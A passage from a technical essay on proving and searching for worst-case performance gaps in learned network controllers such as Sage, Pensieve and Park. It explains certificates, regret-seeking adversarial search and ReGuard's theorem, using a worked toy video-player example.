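If h is at most K at the end of every run, the expected return is at least h(x₀) − K. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound on the expected return. The proof also requires that runs end after a finite number of steps on average. Zhi and colleagues obtained bounds for four standard control problems with two to four state variables, including CartPole. These bounds apply to the average return over one noise distribution, so they don't show how low the return could be under the worst sequence of errors.

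Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) cover the worst case in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but they follow every step in time. They use CORA to compute the set of reachable states at each step, then add up the lowest reward in each set. The sum is a valid lower bound on the return, but it is often pessimistic because the lowest rewards at different steps may come from different runs.

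Their main contribution is a training method that makes such bounds tighter. They pass a whole set of possible measurements through the network, rather than a single measurement, and penalise large sets of resulting actions. Controllers trained this way remained verifiable under measurement errors up to nine times larger. For a navigation task, CORA verified the new controller in 2 seconds and one with standard training in 423 seconds. Two other tools verified only the new controller.

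Training against simulated attacks helped against the attacks used in training, but the guaranteed return was no better than with standard training. The most robust set-based controllers, however, can do worse when errors are small. One quadrotor controller, for instance, reached its target more slowly.

If the rules of motion are unknown, a program can learn a model of them. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, present CAROL, which learns a model during training and computes return bounds on it. In their example, the state starts at 1, the action equals the measured state, and the next state is the old state plus the action, apart from random noise that averages zero. The reward is also the state plus the action. With exact measurements, the expected return over two steps is 2 + 4 = 6. If each measurement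 may be off by 0.5, the calculation is:

| Step | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The expected return is therefore at least 4. But the ranges widen at each step. CAROL was tested on simulated robots whose standard runs last up to 1,000 steps, and it gave no good bound for a four-legged robot over 10 steps or a two-legged runner over 20, even with measurement errors of only 1/255.

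CAROL's guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the learned model may be wrong. In the tests, the model's error had a 90% probability of staying within the assumed margin at each step. If the errors at different steps are independent, the model stays within the margin throughout a 10-step run only about 35% of the time, and the theorem subtracts a correction for the other runs. Wendl and colleagues, whose method requires the true rules of motion, describe a provable bound for robots of this kind as "currently out of reach".

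### From a return to a performance gap

A guaranteed return doesn't limit regret by itself, because another policy might have earned far more. The proof also needs an upper bound on what any reference policy can earn. If the controller earns at least ℓ in every scenario, and no reference policy earns more than u in any scenario, then

G* ≤ u − ℓ.

In the toy example, no policy earns more than 3 per chunk, so u = 3T. With ℓ = −2T/3, this gives G* ≤ 11T/3. For three chunks the bound is 11, which is tighter than the 18 from the earlier crude argument.

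The bound is still loose because it combines two scenarios. A policy can earn 3 on every chunk only if the bandwidth is always high, while the controller earns least when the bandwidth keeps changing. Comparing the policy and the controller in the same scenario gives a tighter bound.

For this, we need to know the total reward the best policy can get in a given scenario. That policy always matches the bitrate to the bandwidth, which gives a reward of 3 for each chunk with high bandwidth and 1 for each chunk with low bandwidth. Building up the buffer for later would lower the total, because each extra second of stored video reduces the reward by 3 and later adds at most 1.

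The controller's regret on a single chunk is therefore 2 when it goes from low to high, 1 + 7/3 = 10/3 when it goes from high to low, and zero otherwise. These two changes can only alternate, starting with low to high. Over three chunks, the regret is at most

2 + 10/3 + 2 = 22/3.

The scenario HLH already proved that G* is at least 22/3, so the worst-case gap is exactly 22/3.

For larger systems, even the upper bound on what other policies can earn is hard to compute. *Performance Bounds for Constrained Linear Min-Max Control* (Summers and Goulart, 2013) gives one method for linear systems with limited actions and bounded disturbances. The method replaces the original problem with an easier one that has no such limits and whose optimal cost is never higher. Solving the easier problem gives a lower bound on any controller's worst-case cost, for a certain set of starting states. In an example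 with four state variables, adjusting the easier problem raised this bound from 3.5 to 6.4.

Subtracting such a bound shows how far a controller's worst case is from the best possible worst case. This difference is a lower bound on the controller's worst-case regret, so a small difference doesn't rule out a large regret. In the three-chunk example, always picking the low bitrate earns 3 in every scenario, and no policy has a better worst case. The toy controller's worst return is −1/3, so the difference is 10/3, but its regret reaches 22/3.

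In *A Framework for the Competitive Analysis of Model Predictive Controllers*, Bellis, Denil and colleagues (2023) analyse regret for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. They knew of no earlier formal analysis of this kind. Their method runs the controller alongside an alternative, tracks both costs, and checks whether the difference can ever reach a given limit, which is a reachability question. They also showed how to translate reachability questions, which are undecidable in general, into regret questions, so it is also undecidable in general whether the regret reaches a limit.

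Their formal definition subtracts the alternative's lowest cost from the controller's highest. If outside conditions vary, these costs may come from different scenarios, as in the toy calculation that gave 11. The result can then exceed the regret within any single scenario.

Bellis and colleagues designed the method for model-predictive controllers. Because these are difficult to analyse directly, the method trains a neural network to imitate the controller and then verifies the network. A successful proof covers only the network, and they suggest that an engineer could use the network in place of the controller. They built a prototype and tried it on a cart with a pendulum and a motion-planning task, but parts of the process still need a person.

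### What certificates require

A one-step certificate still requires a model of what can happen in that step, and that model is missing for Sage. The check must also cover a whole region of states, so the curse of dimensionality still applies. Zhi and colleagues found that their four-variable system took longer than their two-variable one. Splitting the range of each of Sage's 69 inputs in half would produce about 6 × 10²⁰ pieces, not counting the network's internal memory.

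Retraining can make the proof easier. Li and colleagues report that a model of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions was five times faster to verify when training used the verifier's bounds than when it used only counterexamples. But retraining doesn't help an engineer who wants a guarantee for a controller already in use, because changing the weights means the proof covers a different controller.

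If the search for a certificate fails, the controller may still be safe. In the system x′ = x/2 + w, an engineer might try the interval from −0.7 to 0.7. The verifier would reject it because x = 0.7 and w = 0.4 lead to 0.75, which is outside the interval. This step is possible, but 0.75 is a safe state, and a wider interval up to 0.8 proves that the system never becomes unsafe.

Sometimes no certificate of the chosen form exists, as when the toy player's stalls had to be bounded with a single box. Training may also stop too early, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to confirm a valid certificate.

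## How does a search look for a controller's worst case, and why does it measure regret?

A search for bad scenarios only needs a way to run the controller and record how well it did. Unlike a certificate, it doesn't need a model of the internet path. The search proposes a scenario, runs the controller in it, and scores the run. It then uses the scores so far to propose a scenario that may be worse, and repeats the process.

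*Hill climbing* is one of the simplest versions. It tries every small change to the current scenario and keeps the one that raises the score most. For the toy video player, let the score be the regret against the best possible bitrate sequence, and start from LLL, where the regret is 0:

| Round | Scenarios tried, with regret | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HLL (16/3), LHL (16/3), LLH (2) | HLL |
| 2 | LLL (0), HHL (16/3), HLH (22/3) | HLH |

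The search stops at HLH because changing any one of its bandwidths lowers the regret. The calculation in the last section proved that no scenario is worse, but the search alone could not have shown this.

For a 50-chunk video, each round would test 50 of about 10^15 scenarios. But hill climbing can get stuck. In a six-chunk video, LHLLHL has a regret of 32/3 and no single change raises it, although HLHLHL has a regret of 16. A *genetic search* can escape because it keeps many scenarios at once, changes them at random, and swaps segments between those with high scores. For example, joining the first half of HLHLLL to the second half of LHLLHL gives HLHLHL.

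### Choosing the next scenario

Random sampling draws each scenario without using the scores of earlier ones. In the 50-chunk toy video, the worst scenario alternates between high and low bandwidth and has a regret of about 133. A random scenario has a regret of about 66 on average, and the worst of a thousand typically reaches about 96. So random sampling easily finds bad scenarios here, but not the worst ones.

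Random simulation is less likely to find failures that require an unusual combination of conditions. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, disturbed a neural controller at every time step and found failures that extensive random simulation had missed.

Guided searches usually do better than unguided ones for the same effort. In *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for network settings in which one congestion controller harms another. With 300 experiments, their genetic search beat both hill climbing and random search, and found harm similar to what a systematic sweep found with 3,500.

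If each run is slow, a tool can predict which scenarios are most likely to cause a failure and run only those. Indago, the tool presented in Biagiola and Tonella's *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), uses a classifier trained on situations in which an agent failed or succeeded during its own training. The classifier estimates the probability of failure, which guides hill climbing or a genetic search. Indago found 50% more failures than earlier techniques. However, its training data comes from an agent that was still improving, so it may miss failures that only the finished agent has.

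Later tools extend this approach. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) adds a second goal of making the scenarios differ from one another, so the search doesn't keep finding the same failure. *DreamTest* (2026) replaces the classifier with a world model, a learned simulator of the environment.

Another option is to train an adversary by reinforcement learning. *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples* (Gilad, Jay and colleagues, 2019) does this for video streaming and congestion control. The adversary sets the network conditions and earns reward when the protocol under test does badly. It can react during a run, so against the toy player it could learn to wait until the player requests a high-bitrate chunk and then cut the bandwidth.

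### Fuzzing real network code

*Fuzzing* means testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated, unusual inputs. *CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) used a genetic search to generate network traces and competing traffic for congestion controllers. The search found a bug that makes BBR, a controller developed at Google, stall permanently.

In *AdvNet*, Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) tested the code that runs in the Linux kernel. Emulating it takes real time, which limits the number of runs, so the search's success depends heavily on how it describes a scenario. CC-Fuzz lists each moment at which the link can send a packet, while AdvNet uses a short series of intervals, each with a bandwidth, a delay and a duration. Ahmed and colleagues ran the same genetic search with both descriptions. It found a scenario in which BBR's throughput was 79% below the maximum achievable when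 it used AdvNet's description. The worst shortfall it found with the packet-by-packet description was 14%, partly because there were more numbers to search over.

Given an hour per experiment, the genetic search scored 23% higher on average than random generation. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning was ruled out because it has to act while the tested protocol and the reference are both running. Small timing differences made the two runs drift apart, so the adversary often learned from outdated or mismatched information.

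Timing differences also add noise to the scores, so a search that tries hundreds of scenarios and reports the highest score tends to pick one whose score was raised partly by chance. When Ahmed and colleagues retested such scenarios, the scores were significantly lower on average. AdvNet therefore spends the last tenth of its search time rerunning the 25 highest-scoring candidates and repeatedly dropping the lower-scoring half.

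### Why not attack the observations directly?

The standard attack on image classifiers is *projected gradient descent*. It calculates how each input number affects the output, shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that makes the output worse, keeps them within set limits, and repeats. An engineer could apply it to the 69 numbers that Sage receives at each step. This would take much less computation than emulating a network, but the result may be a state that no network could produce.

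Sage's inputs depend on one another. Fifty-four of them are averages, minimums and maximums of six kinds of measurement over three time windows. An attack that treats them as independent could raise the minimum delay above the maximum. Hè and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which the altered inputs imply a fully used link and massive packet drops from its queue, although the link is not congested.

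Even inputs that look normal may be unreachable, like the toy player's state with B = 1 and m = 3. A verifier can include such states and remain sound, but a search can't use them, because a failure from an unreachable state isn't a failure of the real system.

*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) addresses a similar problem in programs that classify network traffic, where altered inputs must correspond to traffic that someone could really send. Checking each input separately can be enough for a classifier, but in a closed loop the inputs must also follow from the controller's earlier actions. The search tools above avoid the problem by changing only the outside conditions and running the loop, so every observation comes from an actual run.

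Testing a controller on corrupted observations is still worthwhile if sensors can fail or an attacker can tamper with measurements. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tests congestion controllers against both corrupted inputs and difficult network conditions.

### Why low reward is the wrong target

The simplest way to score a scenario is by the controller's own return, with the search looking for the lowest. Suppose the toy network can also drop to 0.1 Mbit/s, written O for outage. In the scenario OOO, even a low-bitrate chunk takes 10 seconds to download, and playback stalls for 9 seconds on each chunk. The controller earns −105, compared with −1/3 in HLH, so a search for low returns would select OOO over HLH. But no player could earn more than −105 in OOO, so the controller's regret is zero and we learn nothing about the controller from its low return.

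In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary to build mazes in which a learning agent would score as low as possible. The adversary built mazes whose goal was impossible to reach. In another experiment, the adversary could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once it was allowed to use its full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

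Hè and colleagues write that CC-Fuzz, AdvNet and the method of Gilad and colleagues all minimise the controller's raw reward. This is wrong for AdvNet, which maximises the relative gap between a reference and the tested protocol:

score = (reference − tested) / max(reference, tested).

Ahmed and colleagues chose this score because the search would otherwise pick a network with no throughput. Gilad and colleagues also say they look for conditions in which a protocol does badly even though good performance is possible. Searching for an avoidable gap is therefore older than ReGuard.

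A search that maximizes regret can still select an outage. In the toy scenario HOO, the controller requests a high-bitrate chunk just before the bandwidth collapses and gets a return of about −144. The best possible return is about −66, so the regret is 78, more than ten times the regret in HLH. But even the best player would freeze for over 17 seconds in a three-second video. An operator who doesn't care about such conditions has to exclude them from the feasible set.

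Some regret is also unavoidable if the reference uses information about the future. For example, Ahmed and colleagues note that no protocol can immediately use a sudden rise in bandwidth. They therefore compare protocols with one another as well as with the available bandwidth. In one comparison between protocols, the first version of BBR achieved more than five times the throughput of the third.

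### Regret as a guide for training

Much of the work on regret-seeking search was meant to improve training. Dennis and colleagues trace their approach to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret. They call the general problem of having a program generate the situations in which an agent trains *unsupervised environment design*.

Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs together. The protagonist is the agent they want to improve, the antagonist is a second agent, and the adversary builds the environments. The adversary and the antagonist are rewarded for the difference

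regret ≈ return of the antagonist − return of the protagonist,

while the protagonist is rewarded for making it smaller. An impossible maze earns the adversary nothing, because both agents fail. If solving a maze faster brings more reward, the adversary does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist improves, the mazes get harder.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on mazes they hadn't trained on:

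| Training environments | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for high regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |
| Chosen for low reward | 10% | 0% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

Estimated regret was a much better guide for training than low reward. The experiment doesn't show how close the estimates were to the true regret. They are too low if the antagonist hasn't found a good strategy, and they can be too high because PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. The protagonist is guaranteed to end up with the smallest possible worst-case regret only if all three programs reach an equilibrium, and such training doesn't always converge.

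*GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to Pensieve, Park and the congestion controller Aurora. Genet measures how far the controller falls behind one conventional algorithm. It searches over settings such as the range of bandwidths and how often they change, and averages the gap over ten random environments for each setting. It chooses each new setting by *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and favours settings where the predicted gap is large or uncertain. Genet then adds the settings with the largest gaps to the training data. Compared with ordinary training, this improved performance by 8–25% for video, 14–24% for congestion control and 15% for load balancing.

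Xia and colleagues also tested which gap best predicts how much a controller will improve from training in an environment. Across 73 random settings for congestion control, the gap to the conventional algorithm was a better predictor than the gap to the optimum. In a video example, the gap to the optimum was largest on traces that fluctuated frequently, but training on these traces barely helped and made the controller worse on others.

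But a weak reference can hide faults. When Xia and colleagues used the conventional algorithm Cubic as the reference, the search rarely found a gap caused by random packet loss, because Cubic also handles such loss badly. They suggested comparing the controller with several algorithms and looking for scenarios where any of them does better than the controller.

### How ReGuard searches

ReGuard takes up this idea, but looks for the worst case of a finished controller. Within the operator's feasible set, which might limit packet loss to 0.01%, the search has two levels. The outer level is an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, which Hè and colleagues call the outer solver. The inner level picks the best reference for each scenario. One round goes like this:

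1. The solver observes the current state of the system and sets the outside conditions for the next step, such as the bandwidth. It continues until the scenario is complete.
2. ReGuard runs the controller and the references under exactly these conditions.
3. It calculates the controller's regret against the best of these references.
4. The solver receives this regret as its reward, adjusts its strategy and starts the next scenario.

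The approach resembles MetaOpt's two-level search, but ReGuard runs the system where MetaOpt uses equations.

For Sage, the solver chooses bandwidths on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1 to 2 Mbit/s is as large a step as going from 50 to 100. It can also create short bursts of packet loss. The synchronised copies of the emulator address the timing problem that led Ahmed and colleagues to rule out this kind of adversary.

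For Park, ReGuard saves a snapshot of the simulator and starts every policy from it. All the policies receive the same jobs, but each has its own queues, so jobs that Park sends to a slow server can't delay the reference.

The references differ in what they know:

| Controller | Reference | Knows future conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Sage | Best of Cubic, BBR and NewReno | No |
| Pensieve | Best bitrate sequence for the next K chunks | Yes, for those chunks |
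| Park | Best of three rules: earliest completion, shortest queue, fastest server | No |

Pensieve's reference tries every sequence of the six bitrates, which means 7,776 sequences with K = 5 but would mean about 2 × 10^37 for a whole 48-chunk video. Because this search picks the best sequence in hindsight, part of Pensieve's regret reflects bandwidth changes that no real player could foresee. The references for Sage and Park are working algorithms, so a gap there means that an existing method did better. The paper isn't fully consistent about the references, since one passage lists two conventional video players alongside Pensieve's exhaustive search and names different rules for Park.

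### The gaps it found

Hè and colleagues compared ReGuard's scenarios with those from other search methods and with normal traces. For Sage and Park, they give exact figures only for the strongest competitor. The table shows the mean gaps:

| Source of scenarios | Pensieve (log scale) | Sage | Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | 4.84 | 63.8% | 43.5% |
| Random search | 4.00 | 40.7% | – |
| Indago | 1.29 | – | – |
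| Genet | 1.21 | – | – |
| Gilad and colleagues | 1.19 | – | 7.1% |
| Normal traces | 1.09 | 1.7% | 0.3% |

On Pensieve's scale, each additional point means a gap ten times as large. ReGuard's gap is about 7 times that of random search and over 5,600 times that on normal traces. Indago, Genet and the method of Gilad and colleagues found scenarios only slightly worse than normal. Genet, at least, was built for a different purpose, and a single very bad environment may not be visible in its averages over ten environments.

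Random search did well on Pensieve and Sage but not on Park. In an earlier version of the paper, its scenarios for Park had a smaller gap than normal workloads. That version also reports the gaps in a different, normalised form, in which Genet's scenarios for Sage have a slightly larger gap than ReGuard's (0.302 against 0.288), so the ranking for Sage depends on how the gap is measured. For Park, a later experiment in the current version starts from a mean gap of 33.5% instead of 43.5%.

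### The faults behind the gaps

Pensieve's large gap comes from requesting too high a bitrate when bandwidth is scarce. In the traces that Hè and colleagues analysed, it chose a higher bitrate than the reference in 21% of decisions. In those decisions, it averaged 1,073 kbit/s, compared with 309 kbit/s for the reference. In the most extreme case, it requested the top bitrate of 4,300 kbit/s when the bandwidth was only 1 kbit/s.

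At that speed, a four-second chunk takes almost five hours to download at the top bitrate and 20 minutes at the lowest. With 4.3 points lost per second of stalling, this one choice loses about 69,000 points, or roughly 4.84 on the log scale. Pensieve made a mistake, but the video would have been unwatchable even at the lowest bitrate, as in the toy scenario HOO. The bandwidth was also 200 times below the cut-off that Mao and colleagues used when they evaluated Pensieve. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of what viewers on ordinary connections would experience.

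Sage's fault appears under less extreme conditions. In one scenario with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, BBR used nearly the whole link, while Sage slowed down sharply after each loss and achieved 94% less throughput. The 94% figure measures only throughput in that scenario, whereas the mean gap of 63.8% also includes delay and loss.

In another scenario, the bandwidth dropped from 150 to 5 Mbit/s. Sage cut its window of data in flight from 261 packets to 11 and took more than nine seconds to return to half the window's earlier size. BBR also cut its window but returned to half within 50 milliseconds. Hè and colleagues conclude that Sage's main weakness is its slow recovery rather than the initial cut.

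Park's fault is that it tends to choose slow servers. Its ten servers run at different speeds, and server 9 is more than five times as fast as server 1. In one stretch of 107 decisions, a few bursts of large jobs arrived among many small ones. Park sent 97% of the smallest jobs to slow servers, although fast ones were idle. The rule that picks the server with the earliest completion time sent 81% of the same jobs to fast servers.

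On the workloads ReGuard generated, Park sent 76% of jobs to server 1, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98% of decisions. On normal workloads, server 1 received only 5.6% of jobs, so an engineer who tested Park on those alone could easily miss the problem.

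## What does a scenario found by search certify?

Hè and colleagues prove a theorem about the large-gap scenarios that ReGuard's search returns. They describe such a scenario as certifying a lower bound on the worst-case gap G*, which is nearly tight if the search and the references are good. Replaying the scenario is enough to check the lower bound. Whether the bound is close to G* depends on two errors, which the theorem takes as given and the experiments don't measure.

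### The theorem line by line

The exact regret R(e) compares the controller π with the best policy in the reference set Π. That policy is usually too hard to find, so ReGuard uses a practical reference from the same set, such as the best of three existing algorithms in that scenario. If ρ is the practical reference, the measured gap is

R̂(e) = J(ρ; e) − J(π; e).

Let e* be the scenario with the largest exact regret, so that R(e*) = G*, and let "found" stand for the scenario that the search returns. The theorem allows for two errors:

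- The *search error* ε limits how far the measured gap in the found scenario lies below the largest measured gap in any feasible scenario.
- The *reference error* δ(e) limits how much less the practical reference earns in scenario e than the best policy in Π.

The proof then takes four lines:

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| R(found) ≥ R̂(found) | The practical reference can't earn more than the best policy in Π |
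| R̂(found) ≥ max R̂ − ε | This is the definition of the search error |
| max R̂ ≥ R̂(e*) | e* is one of the feasible scenarios |
| R̂(e*) ≥ R(e*) − δ(e*) | Both gaps subtract the same controller return, so they differ only by the reference error |

Chaining them gives the theorem:

R(found) ≥ G* − ε − δ(e*).

The top line is enough to establish a lower bound on G*. G* is the largest exact regret, so G* ≥ R(found) ≥ R̂(found). This holds however the scenario was found, even if it came from a poor search or an engineer's guess.

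The other three lines concern closeness. They also imply that G* is at most R̂(found) + ε + δ(e*), so bounds on ε and δ(e*) would give an upper bound on G* as well. The reference error δ matters only in scenario e*, which helps if the references are strong there. But nobody knows which scenario is e*, so in practice an engineer would need a bound on δ that holds in every feasible scenario.

The theorem also assumes that all returns are finite and that a worst scenario exists. There may be no worst scenario if bandwidth can take any value in a range, because the regret may approach a limit without reaching it. The same proof still works for scenarios whose regret is arbitrarily close to that limit.

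### The toy player against two simple rules

In the toy video player, suppose the practical reference is the better of two rules, "always low" and "always high". "Always low" earns a total of 3 in every scenario. "Always high" earns 3 for each chunk with high bandwidth and loses 5 for each chunk with low bandwidth, so it is better only in HHH. The exact regret uses the best bitrate sequence in hindsight.

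| Scenario | Controller's return | Better of the two rules | Measured gap | Best sequence | Exact regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 7 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| HHL | 5/3 | 3 | 4/3 | 7 | 16/3 |
| HLH | −1/3 | 3 | 10/3 | 7 | 22/3 |
| HLL | −1/3 | 3 | 10/3 | 5 | 16/3 |
| LHH | 5 | 3 | −2 | 7 | 2 |
| LHL | −1/3 | 3 | 10/3 | 5 | 16/3 |
| LLH | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| LLL | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A perfect search returns a scenario with a measured gap of 10/3, which certifies G* ≥ 10/3. The true value of G* is 22/3. The search error is zero, so the whole shortfall comes from the references, which in HLH earn 4 less than the best sequence (22/3 − 4 = 10/3). A stronger reference would raise the certified number, but further searching would not.

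Three scenarios tie for the largest measured gap, and the search cannot distinguish them. If it returns HLL or LHL, where the exact regret is 16/3, it has missed the worst scenario even though it correctly maximized the measured gap.

Suppose a poor search returns HHL. This scenario certifies only G* ≥ 4/3, a valid but weak bound, with a search error of 2. In LHH the measured gap is even negative because the controller outperforms both rules, although it could have earned 2 more.

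All of this assumes that Π is the set of all bitrate sequences. If Π instead contains only the two rules, the reference error is zero everywhere, G* is 10/3, and the search has found it exactly.

Hè and colleagues aren't consistent about which set of algorithms defines G*. They call the collection of existing algorithms Π and write that expanding it reduces the reference error. But if ReGuard always picks the best member of Π, there is no reference error to reduce, and adding an algorithm can only raise G*. Their statement makes sense if the ideal reference comes from a larger set than the algorithms they run. Anyone claiming that a bound is close to G* therefore has to name the set that defines G*.

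### How large are the two errors?

Hè and colleagues call the theorem's assumptions mild, and they are in the sense that every search satisfies them for some values of ε and δ. Even the careless search in the toy example does, with ε = 2 and δ(HLH) = 4. The values matter only if they are small, and we can't tell from the proof whether they are. Hè and colleagues say they don't claim that their reinforcement-learning solver always achieves a given ε. Elsewhere they are less careful and omit the search error, writing that the quality of the reference bounds the distance to the true worst case.

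Experiments can reveal that the search error is large, since any worse scenario found later proves it. They can't reveal that it is small. ReGuard's own results show a good deal of spread:

| Controller | Mean gap in ReGuard's scenarios | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (log scale) | 4.84 | 5.14 |
| Sage | 63.8% | 70.2% |
| Park | 43.5% | 203.8% |

The largest gap is about twice the average for Pensieve and almost five times the average for Park. A typical scenario from the search is therefore well short of the worst one already known. (The theorem subtracts returns, while the figures for Sage and Park are relative gaps, so they can't be inserted into it directly.)

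The score that the solver learns from also matters. Hè and colleagues call it a "solvability-weighted regret" in an earlier version of the paper, while the current version uses the regret itself. A solver can maximise a weighted score very well and yet miss the largest unweighted gap. The lower bound still holds as long as the reported gap is unweighted.

For Sage, the scoring formula gives a crude limit on the reference error. The score for each step is

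0.60 × rate + 0.25 × delay score − 0.15 × loss,

where each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1. No policy can average more than 0.85 per step. If BBR averages 0.70 in some scenario, no policy beats it there by more than 0.15 per step. The limit is much looser in a scenario where even the best algorithm scores badly, and e* could be one of those.

### Could the controller have avoided the gap?

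Choosing the best sequence in HLH requires knowing all three bandwidths in advance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control in the Infinite-Horizon*, a 2023 paper on control under uncertain disturbances, calls a controller with this kind of foresight "physically unrealizable". Regret against such a controller measures how much worse another controller performs because it can't foresee the disturbances, and no real controller can eliminate that gap entirely.

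In the toy example, we can calculate how much is unavoidable. Before each chunk, a player without foresight knows its buffer but not the next bandwidth. The best sequence earns 3 on a chunk with high bandwidth and 1 on a chunk with low bandwidth, so each request adds the following regret:

| Request | If the bandwidth is high | If the bandwidth is low |
|---|---|---|
| Low bitrate | 2, and the buffer grows by 2/3 | 0, and the buffer stays the same |
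| High bitrate | 0, and the buffer stays the same | 6, 10/3 or 2/3 from a buffer of 1, 5/3 or 7/3, and the buffer falls to 1 |

The calculation works backward from the last chunk. For each request, it assumes the worse of the two bandwidths, counting the regret still to come. It then keeps the request with the better worst case.

| Chunks left | Buffer | Worst regret after "low" | Worst regret after "high" | Better choice |
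|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 5/3 | 2 | 10/3 | 2 |
| 1 | 7/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 5/3 | 2 + 2/3 = 8/3 | 10/3 + 2 = 16/3 | 8/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 + 8/3 = 14/3 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 14/3 |

Every deterministic player without foresight therefore has a regret of at least 14/3 in some scenario. The player that achieves this value requests the low bitrate until its buffer reaches 7/3 seconds, which happens only after two chunks with high bandwidth, and then requests the high bitrate.

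The toy controller's worst hindsight regret is 22/3. No deterministic player can guarantee less than 14/3, so only the remaining 8/3 is due to the controller's rule. If a search had found a regret of 14/3 and nothing worse, that would not be evidence against the controller.

The word "deterministic" is needed because a player that chooses at random can have a lower worst-case expected regret. With one chunk left and a buffer of 1, any deterministic player has a worst-case regret of at least 2, but a player that requests the high bitrate with probability 1/4 has an expected regret of 3/2 under either bandwidth.

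In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) use the term *irreducible regret* for regret that no policy can remove. Their example is a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal in opposite arms. Reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns −1. An agent that picks an arm at random earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both mazes, and no agent can do better in both. An adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing these two mazes and neglect ordinary ones, where the regret is at most 0.9 but the agent could learn to remove it. A worst-case search with a hindsight reference can likewise return a gap that nobody could have closed and miss a slightly smaller one that an engineer could fix.

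The unavoidable part is harder to calculate for some systems than for others. For linear systems with quadratic costs and disturbances of limited total energy, *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (2021) gives an explicit formula for the smallest worst-case regret against a controller with foresight. For systems with finitely many states and a finite list of possible environments, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the deterministic policy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard when the policy may use only the current state. The calculation requires a formal model, so it can't be done for an internet path that lacks one.

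### References that existed beforehand

An alternative is to use references without foresight, as ReGuard does for Sage and Park. Xia and colleagues point out that if a conventional algorithm does about as badly as the controller, the environment may simply be hard.

Choosing the algorithm separately for each scenario can still introduce hindsight. In the toy example, the measured gaps use "always high" in HHH and "always low" everywhere else, but no single player without foresight can match both. To earn 9 in HHH, a player must start with the high bitrate. If the first bandwidth is low, that choice loses 5, so the player can earn at most −3 in LLL, whereas "always low" earns 3.

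Lutz and colleagues study how much this kind of choice helps when an engineer prepares k policies in advance and picks one after learning which environment is real. In their benchmarks, going from one policy to two reduced worst-case regret the most, often to nearly zero. So even the better of two policies, chosen afterwards, can perform far better than any single policy. An operator, by contrast, has to install one of Sage's three reference algorithms before knowing the network conditions.

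This doesn't weaken a certificate for one scenario. If BBR beats Sage in that scenario, the operator knows that an available algorithm would have done better there. To show that switching is a good idea, the operator also has to test the same algorithm in other scenarios. For example, "always low" beats the toy controller by 10/3 in HLH but earns 4 less in HHH.

### How much of Pensieve's gap is due to foresight?

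Pensieve's reference knows the actual bandwidth for the next K chunks. Before ReGuard, Pensieve's developers had estimated how much knowing the future improves a player's score. They simulated download times that varied randomly according to a known rule, which let them compute the best possible player with and without foresight. Foresight improved the average score by 9.1%, and Pensieve came within 0.2% of the best player without it, so in that test almost all of Pensieve's gap to the player with foresight was unavoidable.

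By contrast, a player without foresight could seemingly avoid most of the gap that ReGuard finds for Pensieve. Hè and colleagues also use the scenarios to learn simple rules that correct the controller when it is about to make a bad decision. One rule for Pensieve caps the bitrate at 300 kbit/s when recent throughput has been very low, the last download was extremely slow and the next chunk is large. The rules use only Pensieve's own inputs, which contain no information about the future. In scenarios held back from the learning step, they removed 85% of the gap, measured on a normalised scale.

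The corrected controller would also make a good reference. It is a single policy that exists before the scenario begins, so the difference between its return and Pensieve's is an improvement that someone could have achieved.

### Do gaps over short windows add up?

ReGuard compares Pensieve with its reference over windows of K chunks, starting each comparison from the buffer at the beginning of the window. Hè and colleagues don't explain how they combine the windows' gaps into a gap for the whole video, and simply adding them up can give the wrong answer.

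Suppose the toy player is in the middle of a longer video with 7/3 seconds in the buffer, and the last two bandwidths are H and then L. It requests the low bitrate, earns 1 and fills its buffer to 3 seconds. It then requests the high bitrate, which takes 3 seconds to download, so the player doesn't stall and earns 3. Its total of 4 is the most any sequence can earn here, so its regret is zero.

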